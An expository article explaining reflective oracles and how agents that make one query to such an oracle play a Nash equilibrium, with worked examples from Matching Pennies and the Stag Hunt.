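# Reflective oracles as a foundation for Nash equilibrium

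## Nash equilibrium and the problem of players who predict each other

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose result for each participant depends on what the others do. Its best-known solution concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is the best available against the others. This definition does not explain how a player could find such a strategy. The player needs some knowledge of what the others will do, while the others are trying to predict that player. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) gave an answer for idealised players who can consult a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that can consult the oracle. It proved that such players, each treating the others as part of the environment, play a Nash equilibrium.

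### Games, mixed strategies and equilibrium

A game in normal form consists of a list of players, a finite set of actions for each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. All players choose at once. The payoffs are utilities, so a player facing uncertainty prefers the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

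Matching Pennies is the standard small example. Two players each lay down a coin, heads or tails up. Player 1 wins a dollar if the coins match, and player 2 wins it if they differ. In the table, a win is 1 and a loss is 0, and player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1: tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

No pair of definite actions is stable, because in each of the four cells the losing player would have won by turning the coin over. For example, if both show heads, player 2 would rather have shown tails. If player 2 shows tails instead, player 1 would rather have shown tails too.

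Game theorists therefore let the players randomise, independently of one another. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and a pure strategy is a single action. Suppose player 1 shows heads with probability p and player 2 shows heads with probability q. Then heads gives player 1 an expected utility of q, and tails gives 1 − q. A best response is a strategy that maximises a player's expected utility given the other players' strategies. Player 1's best response is heads if q is above one half and tails if q is below it. At exactly one half, every strategy is a best response. For player 2, heads gives 1 − p and tails gives p, so the best response is tails if p is above one half and heads if p is below it.

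In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. In Matching Pennies, let p and q be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 show heads, where player 1 wins if the coins match and player 2 wins if they differ. If q were above one half, player 1 would always show heads, so player 2 would always show tails and q would be 0, a contradiction. The same reasoning rules out q below one half, so q is one half. Player 2 mixes only when heads and tails are equally good, so p must also be one half. This is the only equilibrium, and each player wins half the time.

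Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies. His proof maps each combination of strategies to the set of combinations that are best responses to it. This mapping meets the conditions of a fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that some combination belongs to the set it is mapped to. The strategies in that combination are best responses to one another, so it is an equilibrium.

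Nash's proof depends on mixed strategies because it uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which requires a space without gaps. Mixed strategies form such a space, but the four pure combinations in Matching Pennies are separate points, and the best-response mapping cycles through them without reaching a fixed point.

Nash's 1951 paper added a condition that is often easier to check: an equilibrium strategy gives positive probability only to actions that are themselves optimal. A player who mixes must therefore be indifferent between the actions in the mixture. In Matching Pennies, when player 2 flips a fair coin, player 1 gets the same expected payoff from always showing heads as from flipping a fair coin too. Player 1's coin flip keeps player 2 indifferent between heads and tails.

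### Two programs with each other's source code

A player cannot predict what the others will do from the existence theorem and the payoffs alone. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, gives a game with a single equilibrium in which one of player 2's two actions is better whatever player 1 does. Player 1 can count on that action only by knowing that player 2 avoids inferior actions.

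Fallenstein and colleagues consider two players of Matching Pennies whose decision procedures are deterministic programs (Turing machines) with unlimited time and memory. Both players know the exact state of the universe when they start to deliberate, including each other's source code.

Suppose this knowledge lets each program correctly predict the other's action and choose the best response. Both programs are deterministic, so each shows either heads or tails, and the game ends in one of the four cells of the table. But every cell has a loser, who would have chosen differently after predicting the other's action. So at least one program must have failed to predict the other's action or to choose the best response to it.

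One might doubt that two finite programs can each hold the full text of the other, since simply pasting the texts in does not work. Inserting program A into program B changes B, so the copy of B inside A is out of date, and correcting that copy changes A. Imamura (2026), in *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem*, encountered the same regress in computer security, where two machines must each check a fingerprint of the other's code before they exchange confidential data.

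The logician Stephen Kleene proved a theorem in 1938 that offers a way out of this problem. Let φₑ be the function that program e computes. Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees that for every computable function f(e, x) there is a program e such that φₑ(x) = f(e, x) for every input x. In other words, whatever a program could do if it were given its own source code as an extra input, some program can do without that input, because it can reconstruct its own source code.

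A program can recognise copies of itself by storing a text once and using it twice, as instructions and as data. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, wrote such an algorithm in plain English. It checks that a candidate consists of a certain passage followed by the same passage in quotation marks. That passage is the algorithm's own instructions, which are also quoted at its end.

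For two players one needs the simultaneous form of the theorem, which Imamura takes from the logician Raymond Smullyan. Given any two computable behaviours f₁ and f₂, there are programs e₁ and e₂ with

φₑ₁(x) = f₁(e₁, e₂, x) and φₑ₂(x) = f₂(e₁, e₂, x).

Imamura's construction makes this concrete:

1. Write the body of each program, with a call to a reconstruction routine wherever it needs the other's source.
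2. Pack both bodies and the routine into one block of data.
3. Build program 1 from the block, the routine and body 1, and program 2 from the same block, the same routine and body 2.

Each program contains enough to rebuild the other's source without containing its finished text. When program 1 needs the source of program 2, the routine takes body 2 out of the block and joins it to copies of the block and the routine, which reproduces program 2 character for character.

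Each program can also receive its opponent's code as an input, so neither has to copy the other. Rubinstein reports that Binmore pictured this as players with their types written on their foreheads. A program that receives only its opponent's source can still reproduce its own by the same trick, so the results in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) do not depend on whether programs have direct access to their own code. Two players can therefore know each other's code completely without paradox, but problems arise when they use that knowledge to predict each other.

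### Why simulation never ends

The obvious way to predict a program is to run it. Howard describes a contestant that reads the opponent's program, simulates how that program would play against the contestant's own, and picks the best reply. This works against a fixed opponent, but if the opponent uses the same method, program A simulates B simulating A, and so on without end, so no simulation ever returns an answer.

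Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, concluded from this that perfect rationality is an unattainable ideal. In a passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, he imagines that play begins with an exchange of Gödel numbers, which encode the players' complete programs. A universal Turing machine, which can run any program from its description, can work out what the opposing machines do. But Binmore writes that it cannot "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game". An onlooker avoids this difficulty because the players' actions do not depend on the onlooker's forecast.

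Howard considers requiring every program to eventually stop and produce a move, but this does not restore perfect prediction. A program could then simulate its opponent for N steps, and a program with a larger N could forecast more opponents. Every program would have another that could forecast its moves, but no program could forecast all the others. Two programs still could not perfectly forecast each other in Matching Pennies.

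Rubinstein instead gives each player a default action, which counts as the player's move if the program runs forever. He calls the assumption arbitrary, and in Matching Pennies the choice of defaults determines which player can respond perfectly to every opponent. If both defaults are heads, player 1 can submit a program that simulates player 2's program and copies its action. If the simulation ends, the coins match and player 1 wins. If it never ends, both defaults apply, so the coins still match and player 1 wins. Player 1 therefore has a program that responds perfectly to every opponent, which means player 2 cannot have one. If player 2's default is tails instead, player 2 has the advantage and can simulate player 1's program and do the opposite.

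Rubinstein's general result is that if the two default actions form a Nash equilibrium, each player has a program that gives a best response to every opposing program. Matching Pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies, so no choice of default actions gives both players such a program.

### Why a halting oracle does not help

No ordinary program can tell in general whether a simulation will run forever, so the players cannot rely on detecting this in advance. Rubinstein gives the standard argument in the setting of games. Suppose a program P could determine, for every program, whether that program stops when it receives P as input. P would then be wrong about a program that runs P on its own code and does the reverse, running forever if P outputs "it stops" and stopping if P outputs "it does not".

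Theorists often study what would follow if such limits were lifted by adding an oracle, a black box that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. A halting oracle reports whether any given ordinary program stops. A player with a halting oracle can predict every ordinary program by asking the oracle whether the program stops and, if it does, running it to the end.

But if both players have the same halting oracle, neither is an ordinary program, and the oracle only answers questions about ordinary programs. As Fallenstein and colleagues observe, a machine with a halting oracle cannot in general predict another machine with one. A stronger oracle could cover both players, but only if neither had access to it. At every level, an oracle makes it possible to predict players with weaker oracles, but not players with the same one.

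*Topological truth predicates* (Benya_Fallenstein, 2014), a forum post that preceded the joint paper, shows that an oracle cannot always give definite, correct predictions about the machines that use it. One can build a machine that asks the oracle whether that same machine will output heads or tails, and then outputs the other one, so any definite answer the oracle gives is false. This is diagonalisation, the form of argument behind the liar paradox and the halting problem, and extra computing power does not avoid it. The usual response is to restrict an oracle to questions about worlds that contain only weaker oracles, or none, but this leaves equally powerful players unable to reason about one another.

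### Players as ordinary parts of the world

Classical game theory avoids the contradiction through mixed strategies. In Matching Pennies, each player can know the other's strategy exactly and still be unable to exploit it, because the strategy is to choose heads or tails with probability one half each. Fallenstein and colleagues accept this solution but object that it depends on treating players as a special kind of object. A description of a game has to list all the players in advance and give each a strategy, while everything else in the situation enters through the payoffs. They remark that in the world, players are no more fundamentally special than rocks or clouds.

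In the theory of individual decisions, by contrast, an agent is uncertain which of several possible worlds is actual, but can work out what each available action would lead to in each world. The agent does not need a list of which objects in the world make decisions. For example, someone might have to lay down a penny against a machine that may contain either clockwork or a person. Decision theory treats these as two hypotheses about one environment, while a game-theoretic analysis must first specify how many players there are.

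We would like to drop the list and let the agent reason about opponents the way it reasons about machines. This is difficult because this ideal agent is supposed to know everything that happens in each possible world. Benya_Fallenstein gives the example of a world that is a deterministic cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules. The agent must calculate everything that follows from the initial state, even though it is itself a pattern in the grid. If the grid contains a second such agent, the regress returns.

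Fallenstein and colleagues defend the assumption of unlimited computing power, which no real agent has, as a way to separate two kinds of limits on real reasoners. Some limits come from finite time and memory, and others from the fact that a reasoner is part of the world it reasons about. The argument about Matching Pennies shows that the second kind would remain even if the first disappeared.

A solution would have to identify an agent's best action in any environment that a program can describe, including environments that contain other agents with the same powers. The procedure has to finish, so it cannot rely on simulation alone. It also has to handle a machine that does the opposite of whatever an oracle predicts, since such a machine can be built. To serve as a foundation for game theory, it should not start from a list of players or assume that they play an equilibrium. The even odds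 in Matching Pennies, for example, should follow from two programs each looking for its own best action. Mixed strategies suggest where to look for such a procedure. A player who learns that the opponent will show heads has a reason to act on it, which may make the forecast wrong, but learning that the chance of heads is one half gives the player no reason to change.

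## A reflective oracle, and how an agent finds its best action with one query

A reflective oracle answers questions about whether a program's probability of producing a certain output is above or below a given threshold. The programs can flip coins and consult the same oracle, so some questions are indirectly about the oracle's own answers. Fallenstein and colleagues avoid contradiction by letting the oracle answer at random, but only when the probability exactly equals the threshold.

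### Oracle machines, queries and correct answers

An oracle machine is an ordinary program with two extra instructions. It can flip a coin with any rational probability of heads, and it can query an oracle O, which returns 0 or 1, possibly at random. If M is an oracle machine, M^O is that machine run with oracle O. The output of M^O may vary between runs, but it has a definite probability of being 1.

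A query is a pair (M, p). Here p is a rational number from 0 to 1, and M^O must be a machine that stops with probability 1 and outputs either 0 or 1. The query asks whether M^O outputs 1 with probability above p, and O(M, p) stands for the oracle's reply, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. An oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

- If M^O outputs 1 with probability greater than p, then O(M, p) = 1 with certainty.
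- If M^O outputs 1 with probability less than p, then O(M, p) = 0 with certainty.

If the probability equals p exactly, neither condition applies, and the oracle may answer 0, answer 1, or choose between them with any probabilities. For example, suppose M flips a coin that lands heads with probability 0.3 and outputs 1 on heads. A reflective oracle must answer 1 to the query (M, 0.2) and 0 to the query (M, 0.4), but may answer (M, 0.3) either way. Its answer to (M, 0.3) doesn't affect M's output, because M never consults the oracle.

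Each call to the oracle uses fresh randomness, so the answers to separate calls are independent even when the query is the same (Kusum, 2026, *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*). The probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query therefore describes it completely. Independence also means that a program cannot find out the answer another program received by repeating its query. If the oracle answers a query by a fair coin flip, each program that asks gets its own flip.

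### Two machines that ask about themselves

By Kleene's recursion theorem a machine can reconstruct its own source code, so it can ask the oracle about itself. Consider the machine

M = 1 − O(M, 0.5).

This liar machine queries the oracle about whether the machine outputs 1 more than half the time, then outputs the opposite of the answer, so no definite answer can be correct.

Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this query. The machine then outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were below one half, the machine would output 1 more than half the time, so a reflective oracle would have to answer 1 with certainty and x would be 1. If x were above one half, the machine would output 1 less than half the time, so x would have to be 0. Both cases are contradictions, so every reflective oracle must answer 1 to this query with probability one half, as Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein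 (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. At x = 0.5, the machine outputs 1 exactly half the time, so neither condition applies and the oracle may randomise.

The oracle answers 0 and 1 with equal probability only because the threshold is one half. If a machine M outputs 1 − O(M, 0.9) instead, the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.1, because only then does M output 1 with probability exactly 0.9.

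Now remove the reversal:

M = O(M, 0.5).

This machine repeats the oracle's answer, so it outputs 1 with the same probability x with which the oracle answers 1. The conditions require x to be 1 if it is above one half and 0 if it is below, but require nothing if it is exactly one half. The consistent values are therefore 0, one half and 1. An oracle that always answers 1 is correct because the machine then always outputs 1, and the same reasoning applies to an oracle that always answers 0.

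There is therefore more than one reflective oracle. The definition fully determines the liar machine's behaviour, but it allows three possibilities for the self-confirming machine, and nothing about that machine favours one of them.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

These two machines each ask a single question about themselves. There are infinitely many oracle machines, many of which ask about one another in long chains and loops, and one oracle has to be right about all of them at once. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that this is possible. Call an oracle reflective on a set R of queries if it meets the two conditions for every query in R. Their theorem has two parts:

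1. There is a reflective oracle.
2. For any oracle O and any set R of queries, there is an oracle O′ that is reflective on R and answers every query outside R with the same probabilities as O.

Part 1 follows from part 2 by letting R contain every query. Part 2 also lets us fix the answers to chosen queries in advance and still have an oracle that is correct about all the others. For example, if M is the self-confirming machine and we fix the probability of answering 1 to (M, 0.5) at 1, the theorem gives an oracle that is reflective on all other queries. The fixed answer is also correct, so this oracle is reflective on every query. If we fix the probability at 0.7 instead, M outputs 1 with probability 0.7. The oracle still answers (M, 0.6) and (M, 0.8) correctly, but it is wrong about (M, 0.5), where it should always answer 1.

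The proof uses the same kind of fixed-point theorem as Nash's. A candidate oracle consists of a probability of answering 1 for each query and a probability of outputting 1 for each machine. The proof maps each candidate to the set of candidates that would be correct for it. In these, the probability of answering 1 to (M, p) is 1 if the old candidate puts M's probability of outputting 1 above p, 0 if it puts it below p, and any value from 0 to 1 if the two are equal. The output probabilities follow from one step of computation, so a machine that is about to consult the oracle gets the average of the output probabilities of its two possible continuations, weighted by the old answer probabilities. A version of Kakutani's theorem for infinitely many dimensions guarantees that some candidate belongs to the set it is mapped to, which makes it correct for itself. The proof has to allow any value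 at equality. For the liar machine, the required value of x is 1 when x is below one half and 0 when x is above it, so the mapping would have no fixed point if the values in between were not allowed at exactly one half.

This proof gives no method for finding a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues later described an algorithm that approximates one increasingly well, although no one can tell at any stage how close the approximation is. They used this result to show that no single machine can use whichever reflective oracle it is given to decide whether ordinary programs halt. If one could, a second machine could use it to compute how the approximable oracle would answer a question about that second machine, without asking the oracle, and then do the opposite. This computation involves no randomness, so the second machine's output would be definite. The oracle's answer would then have to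 be definite too, and it would be wrong. The liar machine avoids this contradiction because it has to ask the oracle and gets a random reply.

The definition can also cover machines that may run forever. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. The extended conditions require the oracle to answer 1 for thresholds below 0.3 and 0 for thresholds above 0.5. Leike and colleagues leave its answers in between unconstrained. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, which requires the oracle to answer as if the machine's probability of outputting 1 were a single number q from 0.3 to 0.5. For machines certain to stop, both versions agree with the original definition.

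### From truth predicates to oracle machines

Reflective oracles grew out of a construction in logic. In a November 2014 post, Benya_Fallenstein proposed a "topological truth predicate", which applies to sentences of set theory rather than programs. It takes two sentences that cannot both be true, and its value is 0 if the first is true, 1 if the second is true, and anything from 0 to 1 if neither is. The sentences may mention the predicate itself if they meet a topological condition, which is roughly that a true sentence must stay true when the predicate's values change by a small enough amount. The post already sketched an agent that compares two actions by applying the predicate to the sentences "the first action is strictly better" and "the second action is strictly better".

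Paul Christiano commented on the post that a version with probabilistic oracle machines would be easier for computer scientists to follow. He had discussed the idea with Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and worked it out with Jessica Taylor that April. In his version, the oracle takes a machine and a number n and returns the probability that the machine outputs 1, accurate to within 1/n.

The version that answers yes-or-no questions about a threshold came soon afterwards, in steps listed in *Forum Digest* (jessicata, 2015). An early version gave useful answers only about machines that halt no matter which oracle they use. Fallenstein (2015) removed that restriction in *Multibit reflective oracles*, and a draft of the joint paper followed in February 2015.

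### An agent inside a world program

To use a reflective oracle for decisions, Fallenstein and colleagues assume that an oracle machine with the same oracle can simulate any environment the agent might be in. For example, the environment could be a cellular automaton with random rules that refer to the oracle.

The world program W simulates this environment and returns a description of what happened. If the agent is uncertain about its environment, W picks a hypothesis at random according to the agent's probabilities and then runs it. W contains the agent's decision procedure A, which is also an oracle machine. In the paper's example, A outputs 0 or 1, and W returns "$20" if the output is 0 and "$15" if it is 1.

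The agent must also be able to work out what would happen if it took an action that it may not in fact take. For this we need a second program, W_A(a), which runs the same world with the agent's output replaced by the action a. In the example, W_A(0) returns "$20" and W_A(1) returns "$15". The two programs agree about the action that the agent really takes:

W = W_A(A).

This is a form of causal decision theory because it replaces the output and leaves everything else unchanged. Both W_A(0) and W_A(1) must stop with probability 1.

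Finally, a utility function u assigns each outcome a rational number from 0 to 1. Rescaling utilities or adding a constant to all of them does not change which actions are best, so they can be made to fit this range. Dividing the dollar amounts by 20 gives u = 1 for $20 and u = 0.75 for $15.

The agent must take an action a that maximizes the expected value of u(W_A(a)). It can't estimate this value by running W_A(a) many times and averaging the utilities, because a second agent in the world might do the same, and the two would be back to simulating each other endlessly.

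### One query that names the best action

The way around this is to write a program whose probability of outputting 1 depends on which action is better, and then to ask the oracle about that program instead of running it. Fallenstein and colleagues define the comparison machine

E = flip((u(W_A(1)) − u(W_A(0)) + 1) / 2),

where flip(r) outputs 1 with probability r and 0 otherwise. E simulates the world once with action 1 and once with action 0, and subtracts the second utility from the first. The difference lies between −1 and 1. Adding 1 and halving the result gives a number from 0 to 1, which E uses as the bias of a coin.

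Let U(1) and U(0) be the expected utilities of the two actions. The expected value of a difference is the difference of the expected values, so

P(E = 1) = (U(1) − U(0) + 1) / 2.

This is above one half exactly when U(1) is greater than U(0), below one half exactly when U(1) is smaller, and equal to one half when the actions are equally good. The agent therefore needs only one line of code:

A = O(E, 1/2).

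It asks whether E outputs 1 more than half the time, and takes the action that the answer names.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this agent always takes an action with the highest expected utility if and only if O is reflective on the query (E, 1/2). Suppose first that O is reflective on this query. If action 1 is strictly better, P(E = 1) is above one half, so the oracle must answer 1 and the agent takes action 1. If action 0 is strictly better, P(E = 1) is below one half, so the oracle must answer 0 and the agent takes action 0. If the actions are equally good, either is optimal, as is any random choice between them.

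For the converse, suppose the agent always takes an optimal action. Whenever P(E = 1) is above one half, only action 1 is optimal, so the agent takes it with certainty. The agent's action is the oracle's answer, so O(E, 1/2) = 1 with certainty, as reflectivity requires. The same argument with the actions exchanged covers the case below one half.

In the $20 or $15 example, action 1 has utility 0.75 and action 0 has utility 1, so E outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.375. This is below one half, so a reflective oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20 every time. An agent that ran E and followed its output would take the $15 37.5% of the time. An oracle that answered 1 to this query 10% of the time would violate reflectivity, and its agent would take the $15 equally often.

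The method is the same when the agent is uncertain about which world it is in. Suppose it gives probability 0.7 to the world just described and 0.3 to one in which the two payments are exchanged. Then U(0) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.925, and U(1) = 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.825. E outputs 1 with probability 0.45, so the agent takes action 0. E's two simulations may pick different hypotheses in a given run, but the result depends only on the averages.

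The code is circular because E contains W_A, and W_A may contain programs that refer to E. Kleene's theorem makes it possible to write such programs, and running them does not start a regress because the agent never runs E. The agent makes one call to the oracle and stops, so another program can include it as a subroutine and still be guaranteed to halt. For the same reason, the world program can contain several such agents.

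Suppose the agent's world contains a box that makes the agent's own query, (E, 1/2), and shows the opposite of the answer it gets. The agent's utility is 1 if its action matches what the box shows, and 0 otherwise. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the box shows 1 with probability 1 − x, so U(1) = 1 − x and U(0) = x. The formula then gives P(E = 1) = 1 − x. This is the liar machine's equation again, so x must be one half. Both actions then have expected utility one half, so the agent's random choice is optimal.

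This example also shows why separate calls to the oracle have to be independent. The box and the agent make the same query but get separate coin flips, so the box shows the agent's action half the time. If the oracle gave both the same answer, the box would always show the opposite of the agent's action and the agent would never win.

### Why estimates would not settle ties

A program can also use a reflective oracle to estimate a probability, by a binary search that Wyeth and colleagues describe. The program asks about the threshold 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Each query halves the interval that contains the probability. The agent could estimate its two expected utilities this way and take the action with the higher estimate, but that would take more than one query.

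That works if the expected utilities differ. If they differ by 0.01, for example, the two ranges can no longer overlap once the search has narrowed each to less than 0.005 wide, and the agent knows which action is better. But the agent does not know in advance how large the difference is. If it refines its estimates until the ranges separate, it will go on forever in a tie, because ranges around two equal numbers always overlap. An agent that never acts also breaks the requirement that world programs stop, so other agents could no longer ask about a world that contains it.

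The agent could instead stop at some fixed precision and choose using its current estimates. It would then always act, but might take the worse action whenever the difference between the actions was smaller than its margin of error. Christiano's original oracle, which gives estimates to within 1/n, leaves an agent with the same two options.

The agent also cannot use the binary search to recognise a tie. Suppose E's probability of outputting 1 is exactly one half. The query at one half may get either answer. If the answer is 1, the search continues above one half and every later answer is 0, so the interval shrinks towards one half from above. If the answer is 0, the interval shrinks towards one half from below. At every stage, the answers so far are also compatible with a probability slightly different from one half. Wyeth and colleagues note that this inability to determine the value exactly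 avoids diagonalisation.

The single query avoids the problem because it does not require the agent to know whether there is a tie. The oracle always answers, and in a tie no answer can be wrong. However, the agent cannot control what it does when it is indifferent, since a rule such as "take action 0 in a tie" would require it to recognise ties. Leike and colleagues observe that for agents who act repeatedly, a more general setting, there is always an optimal policy that never randomises, but a machine with a reflective oracle typically cannot compute it. The optimal policy that such a machine can compute uses the same comparison query and lets the oracle decide ties.

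### More than two actions

With more than two actions, the agent compares them in pairs. It compares action 0 with action 1, then action 2 with the winner, then action 3 with the new winner, and so on. Each comparison has its own machine, built like E but with the two actions being compared in place of 1 and 0. After each step, the agent holds an action at least as good as every action it has considered, so the one it holds at the end is optimal. An agent with k actions makes k − 1 oracle calls, and it still always stops.

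Suppose actions 0, 1 and 2 have expected utilities 1, 0.75 and 1. The machine that compares actions 0 and 1 outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the agent keeps action 0. The machine that compares actions 0 and 2 outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, so the oracle may choose either action, and both are optimal.

If all three actions are equally good, pairwise comparison can produce any probabilities over them. For example, the agent takes each action a third of the time if the oracle picks between actions 0 and 1 with equal probability, and then picks action 2 over the winner with probability one third. Both queries use a threshold of one half, but when the actions tie, the oracle can give either answer with any probability.

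## Why agents that choose in this way play a Nash equilibrium

An agent that puts the query (E, 1/2) to a reflective oracle takes a best action in whatever world it is in, including one that contains other agents of the same kind. If every agent in a world chooses this way, each agent's strategy is a best response to the others', which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues made this precise in a theorem and also proved a result in the opposite direction, which turns a set of queries into a game.

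### Several agents in one world program

Suppose the world contains n agents, A₁ to Aₙ, each with two actions, 0 and 1. Let F be an oracle machine that takes one action from each agent, simulates everything else in the world and returns the outcome. The world program is then

W = F(A₁, ..., Aₙ).

To find out what would follow if agent i took action a, we replace that agent's output with a and let the other agents run as usual:

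Wᵢ(a) = F(A₁, ..., Aᵢ₋₁, a, Aᵢ₊₁, ..., Aₙ).

Each agent has its own utility function uᵢ, with rational values from 0 to 1, and its own comparison machine Eᵢ:

Eᵢ = flip((uᵢ(Wᵢ(1)) − uᵢ(Wᵢ(0)) + 1) / 2)

Aᵢ = O(Eᵢ, 1/2).

These are the single-agent definitions with an index added. Agent i doesn't need to treat the other agents specially, because they are subroutines of Wᵢ, just as a clockwork device that shows heads 70% of the time would be.

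The definitions are circular, since E₁ refers to E₂ through agent 2's code, and E₂ refers back to E₁. As with a single agent, this does not cause an infinite regress, because each agent makes one oracle call and stops. Every comparison machine therefore stops as long as F stops for every combination of actions.

### The theorem and its proof

This setting defines a game in normal form. Player i's payoff at a combination of actions (a₁, ..., aₙ) is the expected value of uᵢ(F(a₁, ..., aₙ)) over any randomness in F. Let sᵢ be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to (Eᵢ, 1/2). Agent i's action is the oracle's answer, so sᵢ is also the probability that agent i takes action 1, and it therefore specifies player i's mixed strategy.

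The theorem is that these mixed strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the game if and only if O is reflective on the n queries (E₁, 1/2), ..., (Eₙ, 1/2).

The proof has three steps:

1. Let Uᵢ(a) be the expected value of uᵢ(Wᵢ(a)). In a run of Wᵢ(a), each of the other agents makes its own oracle call, and separate calls are independent. With three agents, for example, agents 2 and 3 both take action 1 with probability s₂ × s₃. So Uᵢ(a) equals player i's expected payoff from action a when the others independently play their mixed strategies.
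2. Player i's strategy is a best response exactly when sᵢ = 1 if Uᵢ(1) is greater than Uᵢ(0), and sᵢ = 0 if Uᵢ(1) is smaller. If the two are equal, any value of sᵢ is a best response.
3. As in the single-agent case, Eᵢ outputs 1 more than half the time exactly when Uᵢ(1) is greater, and less than half the time exactly when it is smaller. The conditions in step 2 are therefore the conditions for O to be reflective on (Eᵢ, 1/2).

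This holds for every player, so all the strategies are best responses exactly when O is reflective on all n queries.

The first step would fail if the oracle's answers to different players were correlated. Suppose that in Matching Pennies the oracle answered "heads" to both players half the time and "tails" to both the other half. Player 2, who wins if the coins differ, would then lose every round, even though player 2 could win half the time by always showing heads. Player 2's comparison machine could not detect this, because it holds player 2's action fixed while it simulates player 1, and so calculates a one-half chance of winning for either action.

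The theorem requires the oracle to be reflective on only n queries, so an oracle that answers every other query wrongly still produces an equilibrium.

F may also query the oracle, in which case the payoffs depend on the oracle's answers. For example, let M be the self-confirming machine that outputs O(M, 0.5). A reflective oracle may always answer 1 to the query (M, 0.5), or always answer 0. Suppose F makes this query and rewards player 1 for action 1 if the answer is 1, and for action 0 if the answer is 0. Player 1 can then get opposite payoffs for the same action under two different reflective oracles. The theorem still holds because it defines the game for a given oracle, but different oracles can now lead to different games.

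### Matching Pennies with an oracle

In Matching Pennies, let action 1 be heads and action 0 be tails. F returns the two players' actions. The payoff u₁ is 1 if the actions match and 0 otherwise, and u₂ is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. Let s₁ and s₂ be the players' probabilities of heads.

Player 1 gets expected utility s₂ from heads and 1 − s₂ from tails, so

P(E₁ = 1) = (s₂ − (1 − s₂) + 1) / 2 = s₂.

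Player 2 gets 1 − s₁ from heads and s₁ from tails, so

P(E₂ = 1) = ((1 − s₁) − s₁ + 1) / 2 = 1 − s₁.

E₁ outputs 1 as often as player 2 shows heads, and E₂ outputs 1 as often as player 1 shows tails. The table lists what a reflective oracle would have to answer if either player favoured one side of the coin.

| Assumption | Oracle's answer for one player | Oracle's answer for the other | Result |
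|---|---|---|---|
| s₂ above 1/2 | E₁ is above 1/2, so s₁ = 1 | E₂ is at 0, so s₂ = 0 | Contradiction |
| s₂ below 1/2 | E₁ is below 1/2, so s₁ = 0 | E₂ is at 1, so s₂ = 1 | Contradiction |
| s₁ above 1/2 | E₂ is below 1/2, so s₂ = 0 | E₁ is at 0, so s₁ = 0 | Contradiction |
| s₁ below 1/2 | E₂ is above 1/2, so s₂ = 1 | E₁ is at 1, so s₁ = 1 | Contradiction |

The only remaining case is s₁ = s₂ = 1/2. Both comparison machines then output 1 exactly half the time, so the oracle may randomize its answers to both queries, and answering 1 with probability 1/2 is consistent. Every reflective oracle therefore makes the two agents play the game's only equilibrium.

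The game works like the liar machine, but spread over two programs. Player 1 tries to copy player 2, and player 2 tries to do the opposite of player 1, so any definite choice by one player would lead the other to respond in a way that reverses it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the same result for repeated play, where in the only pair of optimal policies both players choose each action with equal probability at every step.

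### Every equilibrium comes from some oracle

So far, we have started with a reflective oracle and shown that the agents play an equilibrium. We can also start with an equilibrium and find a reflective oracle that makes the agents play it.

Take any game with two actions per player and rational payoffs, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let F return the combination of actions unchanged, and let each uᵢ look up player i's payoff in the game's table. F makes no oracle calls, so the game is the same for every oracle. Now choose any equilibrium (s₁, ..., sₙ). The proof fixes the oracle's answers to the players' queries first and then fills in the rest:

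1. Fix the probability of answering 1 to (Eᵢ, 1/2) at sᵢ for every player i.
2. By part 2 of the existence theorem, some oracle O′ keeps these answers and is reflective on all other queries.
3. With O′, agent i takes action 1 with probability sᵢ, so the agents play the chosen equilibrium.
4. The theorem says that agents play an equilibrium only if the oracle is reflective on their queries. So O′ is also reflective on the n queries whose answers we fixed, and therefore on every query.

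The players need separate comparison machines for this, because two players who made the same query would have to use the same mixed strategy. Their machines are separate even in a symmetric game, since W₁ replaces the first player's action and W₂ replaces the second's.

The Stag Hunt is a useful example because it has three equilibria. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) describes a version in which two hunters each choose between a stag and a hare. If both hunt the stag, each gets 8. A hunter who hunts a hare gets 1 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 0. The equilibria are for both to hunt the stag, for both to hunt hares, and for each to hunt the stag with probability 1/8.

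Let action 1 be the stag, and divide the payoffs by 8. Hunter 1 then gets expected utility s₂ from the stag and 1/8 from the hare, so E₁ outputs 1 with probability (s₂ + 7/8) / 2. The same formula holds for hunter 2 with s₁ in place of s₂. We can check the three equilibria in turn:

| Probability that each hunts the stag | Probability that each comparison machine outputs 1 | What the oracle may answer |
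|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15/16 | Only 1 |
| 0 | 7/16 | Only 0 |
| 1/8 | 1/2 | Either, with any probabilities |

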